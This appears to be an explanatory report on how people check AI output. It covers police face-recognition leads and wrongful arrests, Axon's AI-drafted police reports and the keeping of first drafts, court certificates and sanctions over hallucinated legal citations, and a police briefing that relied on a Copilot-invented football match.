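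The Riyadh study is more relevant to AI systems that check other people's work. In the test of legal citations, most of the GPT-5 agent's flags were false alarms. If an office makes its clerks justify every flag they dismiss, they may type entries like "CCCC" instead of reasons. The office would probably learn more by asking for reasons on only a few serious flags and having someone read the answers.

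Language models also make less predictable errors than a fixed rule does. A fixed rule that wrongly rejects a vitamin D test for one diagnosis will do so every time, and the insurer can correct it once it notices the pattern. A language model may summarise one file correctly and misread a similar one the next day. The nurse's argument that a dose was right on Wednesday is therefore weaker still for an AI memo, even if the system and the type of case are the same.

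Checking a memo also usually takes longer than checking a drug. The nurses' double-checks took 6.4 minutes, compared with a rough estimate of 80 minutes for the ten claims in Dana Holt's memo. If nurses take shortcuts to save a few minutes, assessors have a stronger incentive to do so, particularly when their manager counts completed files.

Independent checks, however, should be easier to arrange in an office than in nursing. Two nurses have to be free at the same time, often in a cramped room, and one of them is usually holding the drug. Tom Okafor can check the memo hours after Nair, and the insurer's software can hide her form until he submits his own, although he could still ask her what she found.

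An insurer could use a method similar to Westbrook and colleagues' to test how its own procedure works. For a few weeks, observers could sit with assessors and note which documents they open, what they tell each other and which claims they skip. Someone who has not seen those notes could then re-check the memos against the files.

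## Police work: corroborating face matches and keeping AI drafts

Hardly anyone watches detectives check face matches, whereas researchers can watch nurses check drugs on a ward. Most of what the public knows about police checks comes from files obtained by defence lawyers, journalists and campaigners. The files concern two uses of AI, suggesting who a person on camera might be and drafting officers' reports.

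### How a search produces a match

A detective starts with a "probe" image, often a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with a database of mugshots, and sometimes driving licence photos, and lists the people who look most similar. A human examiner may then pick one of them as an investigative lead.

The software can return similar faces even if the offender is not in the database. In that case every result is wrong, as Detroit's police now warn on the form they use to report a lead. A larger database is more likely to contain convincing lookalikes. If one unrelated person in 100,000 could pass for the man in a blurry still, a search of 250,000 people would return two or three innocent lookalikes on average.

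*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports that face recognition is almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but that nobody has independently tested its accuracy on the poorer images police typically use. A human examiner is only a partial safeguard. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan, went through hundreds of candidates and picked Robert Williams, who was innocent, as the man filmed stealing watches from a Detroit shop. Like the software, she had only the resemblance to go on, and in a deposition she praised the match between the two men's facial hair, lips and cheeks.

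Many police forces call a face match a lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone and not an identification. The St Louis policy describes the results as "nonscientific" and prohibits officers from basing any decision on them alone.

### Why a line-up built on a match adds little

Detectives sometimes follow up a face match by putting the person's photo in a line-up and asking a witness to choose. The software has already selected someone who resembles the offender, so a witness with a good memory may choose him for that reason. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells told the Post. The witness's choice may therefore not be independent corroboration of the match.

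A witness's identification can be much weaker evidence of guilt when an innocent suspect would look like the culprit. Gunn and colleagues assumed that witnesses at ordinary line-ups pick an innocent suspect 13 per cent of the time. With their figures, an identification raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 80 per cent. If witnesses picked an innocent lookalike 45 per cent of the time, the probability would rise only to about 54 per cent.

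In Williams's case the witness added even less, because the software, the examiner and the witness had all judged the same footage. The shop employee who chose his photo had not been present at the theft and had only watched the security video, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet.

A case in St Louis shows how police can also steer a witness. In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform. Detectives searched for a match to a man whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, and the results included Christopher Gatlin. Eight months after the attack, they showed Feldman six photos. He had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure which of the two it was. A detective suggested that he picture both men in a stocking cap.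 Feldman chose Gatlin, and the detective told him to circle the photo and sign it.

The signed photo recorded none of this hesitation. The photo was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint, in which they wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified". He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A police report mentioned that an officer's body camera had filmed the line-up, but the prosecutor learned of the video only when the officer brought it up in a deposition. A judge watched it in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

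### What the Washington Post found in police files

Gatlin's case was one of eight wrongful arrests that the Post knew of in January 2025. To find out how often police act on matches alone, its reporters identified 75 departments that use face recognition and asked for records of arrests it had led to. Forty departments supplied some, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether anyone had tried to corroborate a match. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

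The Post counted departments, so its figure does not show what share of arrests lacked corroboration. In Florence, Kentucky, for example, the reporters found four such arrests. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending.

Many of the files also left out how police had found the suspect. One officer mentioned the software but called its result a "100% match". The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (October 2024) examined records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that police routinely did not tell defendants about the software. A defendant who does not know about a match cannot ask how blurry the probe image was or who else the search returned.

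Even a correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent cheque for $36,000 after software identified him in a bank's security video. He was the man in the video, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. A second examiner would only have confirmed the match, but police could have checked whether the video was recorded when the fraudulent cheque was cashed.

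### Detroit's rules

Williams sued Detroit and settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of new rules. The agreement attached to U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce them for four years. They limit searches to serious violent crimes and the gravest home burglaries, and they change what has to happen after a match:

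- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable, independent evidence points to the suspect. A match alone does not count.
- The line-up may not include a photo that came from face recognition, and the witness must have seen the offender in person.
- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time, and police film the session if they can.
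- Even after a match and a line-up identification, police need further independent evidence to make an arrest or request a warrant.

Two examiners and a supervisor must also sign off each lead. All three work from the same images, as under the two-person rule in the EU's AI Act. Detroit's 2019 policy already required an analyst and a supervisor to approve each match and prohibited arrests based only on a match. Yet in February 2023 police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and so visibly different from the suspect. According to *Facial Recognition*, a page by the ACLU of Michigan, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, line-ups built on matches were to blame for each wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology. If so, the stricter line-up rule matters more than another sign-off.

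The settlement also requires better records. When police request a warrant against a person identified by a lead, they must attach a report on that lead. The report, or a second form that goes to prosecutors if there are charges, must show the probe image before and after any enhancement and list whatever makes it unreliable, such as poor light. It must also state how many other photos of the same person are in the database, so a defence lawyer could ask whether the search found those too. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), defence lawyers must now be told when face recognition was used as evidence.

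The form is weaker on corroboration. It has boxes for types of evidence, such as a DNA match or "witness statements", and two senior officers then tick "approved" or "denied". An outsider could not tell from a tick beside "witness statements" whether the witness had identified the suspect independently of the match. Police are required to keep the log of searches for only a year, but Gatlin needed more than two years to clear his name.

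### Whether the rules changed practice

Detroit police's use of face recognition fell by 91 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to BridgeDetroit, the source of the figures in the table. The 2023 figure is calculated from that percentage.

| Year | Searches | Possible matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2023 | About 100 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 28 | Not reported |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

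The new rules cannot explain all of the decline, although the department attributes it to them, because they took effect in August 2024. At the 2023 rate, police would have made about 58 searches by then, but they made only 28 in the whole year. The lawsuits and the publicity about them may have discouraged detectives from running searches before the rules changed.

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that violated policy that year up to 28 December, but the department was judging its own staff. Only one search produced a lead, so the rules on line-ups and arrests had almost nothing to apply to. The department also told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. Fewer searches give police fewer chances to arrest a lookalike, but these numbers don't show whether detectives corroborate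 the remaining leads any better.

### Arrests and rulings in 2025 and 2026

Wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that Robert Dillon, a Florida man, sued several agencies in June 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counts at least 14 publicly known such arrests in the United States.

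Courts may require police to corroborate face matches where departments ignore their own corroboration rules. Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

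He also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A record of the match could therefore have prevented the arrest if the person deciding on the warrant had seen it. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the facts. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

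### How Draft One writes a police report

Some officers now use AI to write the first draft of their arrest reports. Draft One, made by Axon, a large American supplier of body cameras, uses a variant of ChatGPT to write a draft from the camera's audio. It doesn't use the video, so an officer who sees a man put a knife in his pocket must say so aloud or add it to the report later.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer drafts a report with the software. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. The officer selects the recording, enters the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge, and chooses a length, such as 300 to 500 words. The officer can also type or dictate extra details for the AI to include. Draft One then writes a narrative, with bracketed gaps where the recording lacks information. After editing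 the text, the officer types a name under a statement that the officer has reviewed the report in detail and believes it matches his or her recollection.

In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report described an officer turning into a frog after Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* played in the background during a call, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Any reader would catch that error, but a wrong name or a remark attributed to the wrong person is much harder to notice.

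Axon offers departments two optional tests of whether officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, for instance about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. An officer can find these by skimming, without checking the draft against the recording, so a wrong street name would be a better test. The other requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can pass without correcting anything, and an officer whose draft is already accurate still has to alter it.

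By default, Draft One cannot be used for felonies (the more serious crimes) or for incidents that ended in an arrest. Departments can switch off both restrictions.

### The missing first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025 using police records and the company's manuals. It found that the software did not keep the AI's draft after the officer pasted the edited version into the department's records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for them and their lawyers.

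The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. Some departments could not list their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said their system could not search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

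Axon replied in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that officers remain fully responsible for their reports, and that police have long saved only the final version. EFF considers it misleading to compare Draft One with word processing, because a company's software, not the officer, writes the draft. That is a good reason to treat the AI's text as a separate record.

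### What California now requires

California adopted this approach in SB 524, a law approved in October 2025 and in force since January 2026. Section 13663 of the California Penal Code requires police to name the AI program in the report and state prominently that AI wrote some or all of it. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. Departments must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, together with an audit trail that identifies at least the officer who used the AI and any footage used to produce the text.

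The first version of the bill would have required police forces to keep every draft. A police union group told KVPR (2025) that this would have burdened short-staffed forces. The final law does not require them to keep intermediate drafts.

Axon announced a feature for saving first drafts, due in December 2025. The feature is off by default, and departments can set it to delete a draft when they delete the associated recording. A California department that keeps reports longer than recordings would break the law by using this deletion setting, and Axon advises such departments against it in its guide.

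### What a defence lawyer can learn from a kept draft

A lawyer with the recording can discover that a signed report is wrong without seeing the AI draft. The draft helps show whether the error came from the AI or the officer, and whether the officer corrected anything. The examples in the table are invented, though EFF raised the first as a risk.

| Recording | First draft | Signed report | What it suggests |
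|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect says "yeah" while listening to the officer | "He admitted taking the bag" | The same | The AI misread the reply and the officer did not correct it |
| The suspect says he was at his sister's flat | "He said he was at his sister's flat" | No mention of the flat | The officer removed a possible alibi |
| Nobody mentions a gesture | No gesture | "He raised his fist" | The officer added it, so the lawyer should check the video |

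If only the signed report survived, an officer could blame the software for all three. With the draft, the lawyer can ask why the alibi disappeared. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because it may have been accurate or the officer may not have read it. A department with thousands of saved drafts could compare a sample with the recordings and count the AI errors left in the reports its officers signed.

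A saved first draft may not show whether a false statement came from the AI or the officer, because Axon does not save the details that officers type or dictate before the AI writes. Its log shows only whether they supplied any. Under California law, a draft is also not an officer's statement, which may make it harder for a lawyer to present a changed passage as the officer contradicting himself.

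### What record reviews can establish

The Post's review proves that some departments broke their own corroboration rules, and EFF's review proves that an officer could sign an AI-assisted report without leaving any record of the edits. A few reliable files are enough to support these findings, but neither review had the representative sample needed to estimate how common the practices are.

The Post found uncorroborated arrests in 15 departments and none in the records of eight. If none of the other 52 departments in its sample made such arrests, the share would be 20 per cent, and if all of them did, 89 per cent. Departments that keep good records and share them may be more careful than the rest, in which case 15 out of 23 is too low. It could also be too high, because reporters found some departments through media coverage, which tends to focus on problems. The 75 are also a small part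 of all the departments that use face recognition. One supplier, Clearview AI, has told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments use its software.

EFF wants police to stop using AI for reports, so it has a reason to stress Draft One's faults. Its technical claims are easier to check than its judgements, and Axon's own guide confirms that Draft One discards officers' edits. In 2025 EFF saw no way for a department to export a list of the officers who used Draft One, but that finding is out of date, because the 2026 guide describes a report on usage across all users.

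Counts of wrongful arrests have a different bias because they include only people who learned about the match, cleared their names and became publicly known. Someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail would probably never appear. To estimate how often a match leads police to the wrong person, researchers would need records of every search and its outcome. Detroit's settlement required something similar, an audit of every arrest or warrant that followed a lead between February 2017 and August 2023, with the independent evidence for each. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had completed the audit but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

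## Court filings: what signed certificates have and have not changed

Courts have produced the largest public record of failures to check AI output. Police files on face matches are hard to obtain and often incomplete, but anyone can study false citations in court. A reference to an American court ruling usually gives the volume and page where the ruling appears, so a reader can look it up. The opposing side has a strong motive to do so, because a false citation discredits the argument it supports. When judges find one, they often describe it in a public ruling and name the lawyer.

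Courts have relied on attestations for decades. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a document in an American federal civil case certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the document's legal arguments have a basis in law.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known failure came in 2023, in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (Gunder, 2024) recounts that the passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT, which he "falsely assumed was like a super search engine". Six of the cases he cited did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, as Rule 11 requires, but had not read any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers exposed the error when they searched for the cases, could not find them and told the judge,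 P. Kevin Castel. He fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

Castel attached one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first imported the case's full text and added links to the citations in it. They replaced the text with an image within a few days, but until then the invented case was searchable in the databases that lawyers use to check whether cases exist.

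eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to one such ruling eight days before *Mata*, involving a plaintiff who had no lawyer.

### What filers have to sign

Three days after the *New York Times* reported the *Mata* affair, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued a standing order (a judge's own rule for the cases before him) on AI. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) reproduces his order and several that followed within weeks. Some later orders go further. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate, even if nobody used AI.

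In 2026 whole court systems adopted rules on AI output in filings. Florida's Supreme Court amended its Rule 2.515 in May to replace what it called a "patchwork" of local orders, as Rabb (2026) reports in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*. Connecticut's judges adopted a rule in June, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule that takes effect at the start of 2027. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls it unprecedented for a federal appeals court.

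| Rule | What the filer must do | What it leaves on record |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Sign after a reasonable inquiry | A signature |
| Judge Starr, Texas (2023) | Certify at the start of the case that filings will contain no AI-drafted text, or that a person will check such text | A promise about filings not yet written |
| Judge Baylson, Pennsylvania (2023) | Disclose any use of AI and certify that every citation is accurate | A disclosure and a signed statement |
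| Judge Vaden, Court of International Trade (2023) | Name the AI program and identify the passages it drafted | What the AI wrote, but not who checked it |
| Judge Kang, California (2023) | Keep the prompts given to outside AI tools | A log in the lawyer's own files |
| Judge Wang, Colorado (2025) | Certify that a person reviewed any AI-drafted text and that the cited cases are real | The signatures of everyone who drafted the filing |
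| Florida (June 2026) | Certify that the authorities exist and are accurately cited | A signed statement |
| Connecticut (June 2026) | Independently verify citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced | Law360 mentions a duty to verify, not to document it |
| Tenth Circuit (from 2027) | Certify that a person verified all authorities and quotations | A signed statement |

Judging by their texts or press reports, none of these rules requires a verification record. Most require only a signed statement. Vaden's and Kang's orders do create records, but only of the drafting.

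Lawyers appearing before Judge Starr sign the certificate before they have written anything. A well-known 2012 study, retracted in 2021 because one of its datasets was fabricated, reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration before filling in a form than when they signed it afterward. The same researchers found no such effect in larger experiments published in 2020.

The rules also differ in which errors they cover. A lawyer could truthfully certify that a case exists and that a quotation from it is exact, even if the case does not support the argument. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, notes that in 933 of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Texas has proposed a certificate that also covers holdings, the points of law that a court decided.

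### Whether the certificates duplicate existing duties

Grossman and colleagues, one of whom is a retired federal judge, argue that most of these orders are redundant. A lawyer who cites a case without confirming that it exists has already broken Rule 11 and the profession's duties of competence and honesty, and the penalties can include losing the licence to practise. Grossman and colleagues see no reason why one judge's certificate would deter a lawyer who is not deterred by those penalties.

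They also think the orders do harm. Baylson's requirement to disclose AI used "in any way" could cover a grammar checker or the search box of a legal database. Lawyers who have to work out what each judge means may avoid useful software, and a detailed disclosure can reveal how they prepared the case. In June 2023, Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois ordered parties to name the AI tool they used and explain how they used it. He later withdrew the requirement.

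The Tenth Circuit was able to penalize a lawyer under existing duties before it adopted its rule. It ordered the lawyer, who had trusted ChatGPT's citations, to pay her opponent $1,000, and it sent its decision to the body that regulates lawyers in Maryland, where she was licensed. The judges called her conduct reckless because she had completely failed in a lawyer's "fundamental duty" to confirm that cited cases exist and support the argument, the Denver Gazette (2026) reported.

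Gunder argues for new rules. She says that Rule 11, which Congress and the courts narrowed in 1993, suits deliberate abuse better than carelessness, and that judges will generally be unable to use it against lawyers who negligently relied on AI. For instance, if an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer normally has 21 days to withdraw the document without penalty. In January 2026, a California judge refused to sanction a lawyer in a case against Google over a non-existent citation he had taken from Bloomberg Law, because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

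Gunder's prediction now looks too pessimistic. Rabb reports that courts have sanctioned, reprimanded or suspended hundreds of American lawyers over non-existent citations, under Rule 11 or other powers. But a specific rule is simpler for a judge to apply, because under Florida's wording the judge can ask whether the cited cases exist instead of whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Gunder advises against bans and compulsory disclosure, and both she and Grossman and colleagues prefer a court-wide rule to a collection of individual orders. Florida and the Tenth Circuit have now adopted such rules. The Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, dropped a similar proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were sufficient, according to the news site InternetUA (2026). In February 2026, ruling on a lawyer's false citations,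 the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" (Fifth Circuit (2026), *Fletcher v. Experian*).

### How many cases courts have found

The Fifth Circuit took its figures from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The number of decisions listed has risen quickly.

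| Date of count | Cases |
|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 149 |
| Late December 2025 | about 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 912 |
| By late April 2026 | 1,352 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |
| Late November 2026 | 2,334 |

Demir concludes from the October figures that "the cases keep growing", with 1,264 of them from 2026. A month later, Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that the number was falling. Both are right, because Demir describes the running total, which can only rise, while Robert compares the quarters of 2026.

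| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 154 |
| Second | 435 | 145 |
| Third | 376 | 125 |
| Fourth, to November | 117 | roughly 70 |

Subtracting the 1,390 cases in Robert's quarters from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 from earlier years, close to the 939 from Demir's numbers. Courts therefore issued more of these decisions in 2026 than in all previous years combined, although the monthly rate has fallen since the spring. For comparison, eDiscovery Today reported 39 new cases in May 2025.

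Two delays make the decline hard to interpret. The first is the time between filing and ruling, which matters because Charlotin dates each case by the court's decision. In *Mata* the ruling came almost four months after the filing, and a federal judge in Delaware recently sanctioned lawyers for a brief filed the year before. Many of the third-quarter decisions must therefore concern documents written in the spring or earlier. Florida's and Connecticut's June rules can explain little of the decline, and the Tenth Circuit's rule can explain none.

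Charlotin also learns of decisions after a delay. His total stood at about 712 in late December 2025, but he now lists 944 decisions from before 2026, so he added about a quarter of them after the year ended. Another 59 late additions to the third quarter would bring it level with the second. The 19 per cent fall between the first and third quarters is probably real, since Charlotin had nearly two months to find the missing decisions, but the fourth-quarter figure is too incomplete to be useful.

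Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools and, according to Henderson, also to greater awareness of hallucinations. The first explanation is plausible, although the free ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested did not improve steadily. Errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes false quotations and claims that are harder to discover than a nonexistent case. If lawyers now submit fewer invented cases but more misread ones, the number of rulings could fall faster than the number of errors.

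### The missing denominator

To calculate an error rate, a researcher would need to know how many filings used AI and how many of those contained false citations. The database contains only the errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about. UNC Law Library calls this "somewhat chilling" in its review of the cases.

Judges miss some false citations. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court did not establish whether a self-represented man's brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's own citation-checking software found at least two. Opponents may also point out a false citation privately and let the other side withdraw it, so no judge publishes a decision about it.

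Even the published rulings are hard to count. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, 889 with a warning label on Lexis and 797 with one on Westlaw. An estimate of how many rulings all three lists missed, based on their overlap, would probably be too low, because well-publicised cases are likely to appear on every list. It would also leave out false citations that never led to a ruling.

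The use of AI is also growing. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. These signs don't prove that AI was used, and two counties near Silicon Valley may be unusual. But if AI-assisted filings had doubled nationally between the first and third quarters, a 19 per cent fall in cases would mean a 59 per cent fall in cases per AI-assisted filing. If opponents and judges had instead become 19 per cent less likely to notice an error, the same fall would mean no improvement.

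Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". About 720 of the American cases up to June 2026 were federal, and federal trial courts receive several hundred thousand civil lawsuits a year. Detected hallucinations are therefore rare overall, but they may not be rare among filings that relied on AI.

### People without lawyers

UNC Law Library attributes about 60 per cent of the American cases to self-represented litigants and 40 per cent to lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee has collected 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64 per cent to self-represented litigants and 18 per cent to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. People without lawyers may use AI more often, or file more documents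 that nobody else reads first.

They also find checking harder. Starr's certificate requires a person to check against printed law reports or "traditional legal databases", and the main databases charge for access. Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers free court records, but a beginner who finds a real case still has to understand what it decided.

Judges tend to treat people without lawyers more gently. In New York, courts have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers for false citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). The 50 most recent cases in a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's database show a similar pattern. Judges had warned 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants, compared with 5 of the 21 lawyers in private practice. Still, some self-represented litigants face consequences much more serious than a fine. The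 Tenth Circuit gave one woman's eleven non-existent citations as an additional ground for dismissing her appeal and ordered her to include sworn statements in all her future filings there, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*.

A certificate is probably most useful to self-represented litigants. A lawyer should already know what a signature means under Rule 11, whereas someone suing a landlord for the first time may learn from the form that chatbots invent cases. Even Grossman and colleagues, who oppose extra certificates for lawyers, see no problem with asking self-represented litigants to disclose help from AI. They also suggest that courts use their websites to explain the duty to check.

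### Whether certificates and sanctions deter

Certificates have existed since May 2023, and *Mata* made headlines around the world, but the number of cases still rose for almost three years. The Fifth Circuit noted that the rise continued despite news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and appeals from judges.

That is poor evidence for deterrence, but it does not prove that deterrence failed. Far more people were using AI in 2026 than in 2023, and there might have been even more false citations without sanctions. A fair test would compare similar filings with and without a certificate. Many federal trial courts assign cases to judges at random, so a researcher could check every citation in briefs filed before a judge who requires a certificate and in briefs filed before colleagues who do not. A researcher could also use the Tenth Circuit's rule, comparing briefs filed there before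 and after January 2027 with briefs filed in other circuits over the same period. Either study would also supply the missing denominator.

The penalties are often mild. Judges had ordered a fine or costs in only 5 of the 50 cases from January 2026, and had issued a warning in 21. The highest sum in the list was $7,000. Some proceedings were still open, and two lawyers faced referral to a professional regulator, which may worry them more than a fine. From 2027 the Tenth Circuit can also strike out a document, refuse to consider the affected argument or dismiss the appeal. Those penalties are severe, but they fall largely on the client, who had no part in checking the citations.

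Higher penalties may have little effect on people who do not know they are taking a risk. Schwartz said he "could not fathom" that ChatGPT could invent cases. The lawyer the Tenth Circuit ordered to pay $1,000 wrote that she had "mistakenly assumed" its output was accurate. Such ignorance is becoming harder to believe after three years of publicity, so warnings may already have achieved most of what they can.

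Some lawyers have repeated the error even after being caught. Masnick (2026) describes a legal team that had to correct a brief with invented cases and put more invented cases in the corrected version. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found false citations or misstatements of law in eleven filings from the same side, and wrote that colleagues had "trusted, but never verified" them. In such a group, each lawyer can sign in good faith, believing that another has checked the filing.

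### Who has to do the checking

Starr's order calls for a check by "a human being", and the Colorado certificate allows the filer "or another human" to do it, so a lawyer could leave the work to an assistant under either. A California appeal court took a stricter view in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* in July 2026. The American magazine Reason quotes the decision at length.

Floyd, the lawyer in that case, told the court that his office protocols required a person to verify all AI output against primary sources. He had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial, and had asked his paralegal to verify them. She had checked every source in an earlier draft, but after a short exchange she believed he had already checked the additions. Neither of them had checked the additions, and the brief reached the court with fictitious quotations.

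The judges held that the plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked. Guidance from the State Bar of California requires a lawyer to review AI output, and an earlier ruling requires lawyers to read the cases they cite. The judges added that Floyd should have been suspicious, because the quotations matched exactly what he wanted to argue and he had not found them in his earlier research on the same question. He also waited more than three months after learning of the problem to withdraw the false statements. The judges ordered him to pay $1,500.

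A paralegal can check as well as a lawyer that a quotation appears in a case, but deciding whether the case supports an argument takes legal judgement, so the court had good reason to insist that a lawyer read it. However, clients will pay for the extra time, and a lawyer who only skims the case has complied on paper without checking it properly.

Responsibility is also unclear when several lawyers share a brief. In the Delaware case, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, had received the document at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. The judge's leniency is understandable, but a local lawyer who signs at the last minute does not provide an additional check on the brief.

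Colorado's solution, a signature from everyone who drafted the filing, might not have helped in *Del Biaggio*. Floyd and his paralegal could both have signed honestly, since each thought the other had checked the quotations. If they had kept a verification record listing each quotation, the draft it first appeared in and the name of whoever had opened the case, either of them could have seen the blanks beside the late additions before filing the brief.

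## Two case reports: a police briefing and a consultancy report

Reports to public bodies seldom have a reader as hostile as the opposing side in a lawsuit. In 2025 an English police force and the consultancy Deloitte Australia each gave a public body a report containing false statements, some of them generated by AI. Inquiries and letters released since then make it possible to trace how the errors got through.

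### A match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting fans. Three weeks earlier, Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council, police and other bodies discuss safety at events, had advised Aston Villa not to give them tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this, partly because of disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax in November 2024.

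The force told the group in a written report that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but there was no such match. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated for the Home Secretary. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that one interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination".

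Most of the dates in the table come from Cooke's letter of 14 January 2026. The history of the Copilot search comes from Guildford (2026), a letter to MPs from Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable. For a large event, a "gold" commander sets the strategy and a "silver" commander plans how to carry it out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | An intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the result to the silver commander |
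| 17 September | The manager includes it in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
| 1 October | A chief inspector speaks to Dutch police commanders by video |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the safety advisory group orally |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for clearer reasons; the chief inspector types up his notes of the Dutch call |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies in a letter with several errors |
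| 16 October | Police brief the group again, and it advises against admitting away fans |
| 24 October | The group meets again and receives the written report with the West Ham match |
| 6 November | The match takes place |
| 1 December and 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force did not use AI |
| 9 January | Guildford learns of the Copilot search |

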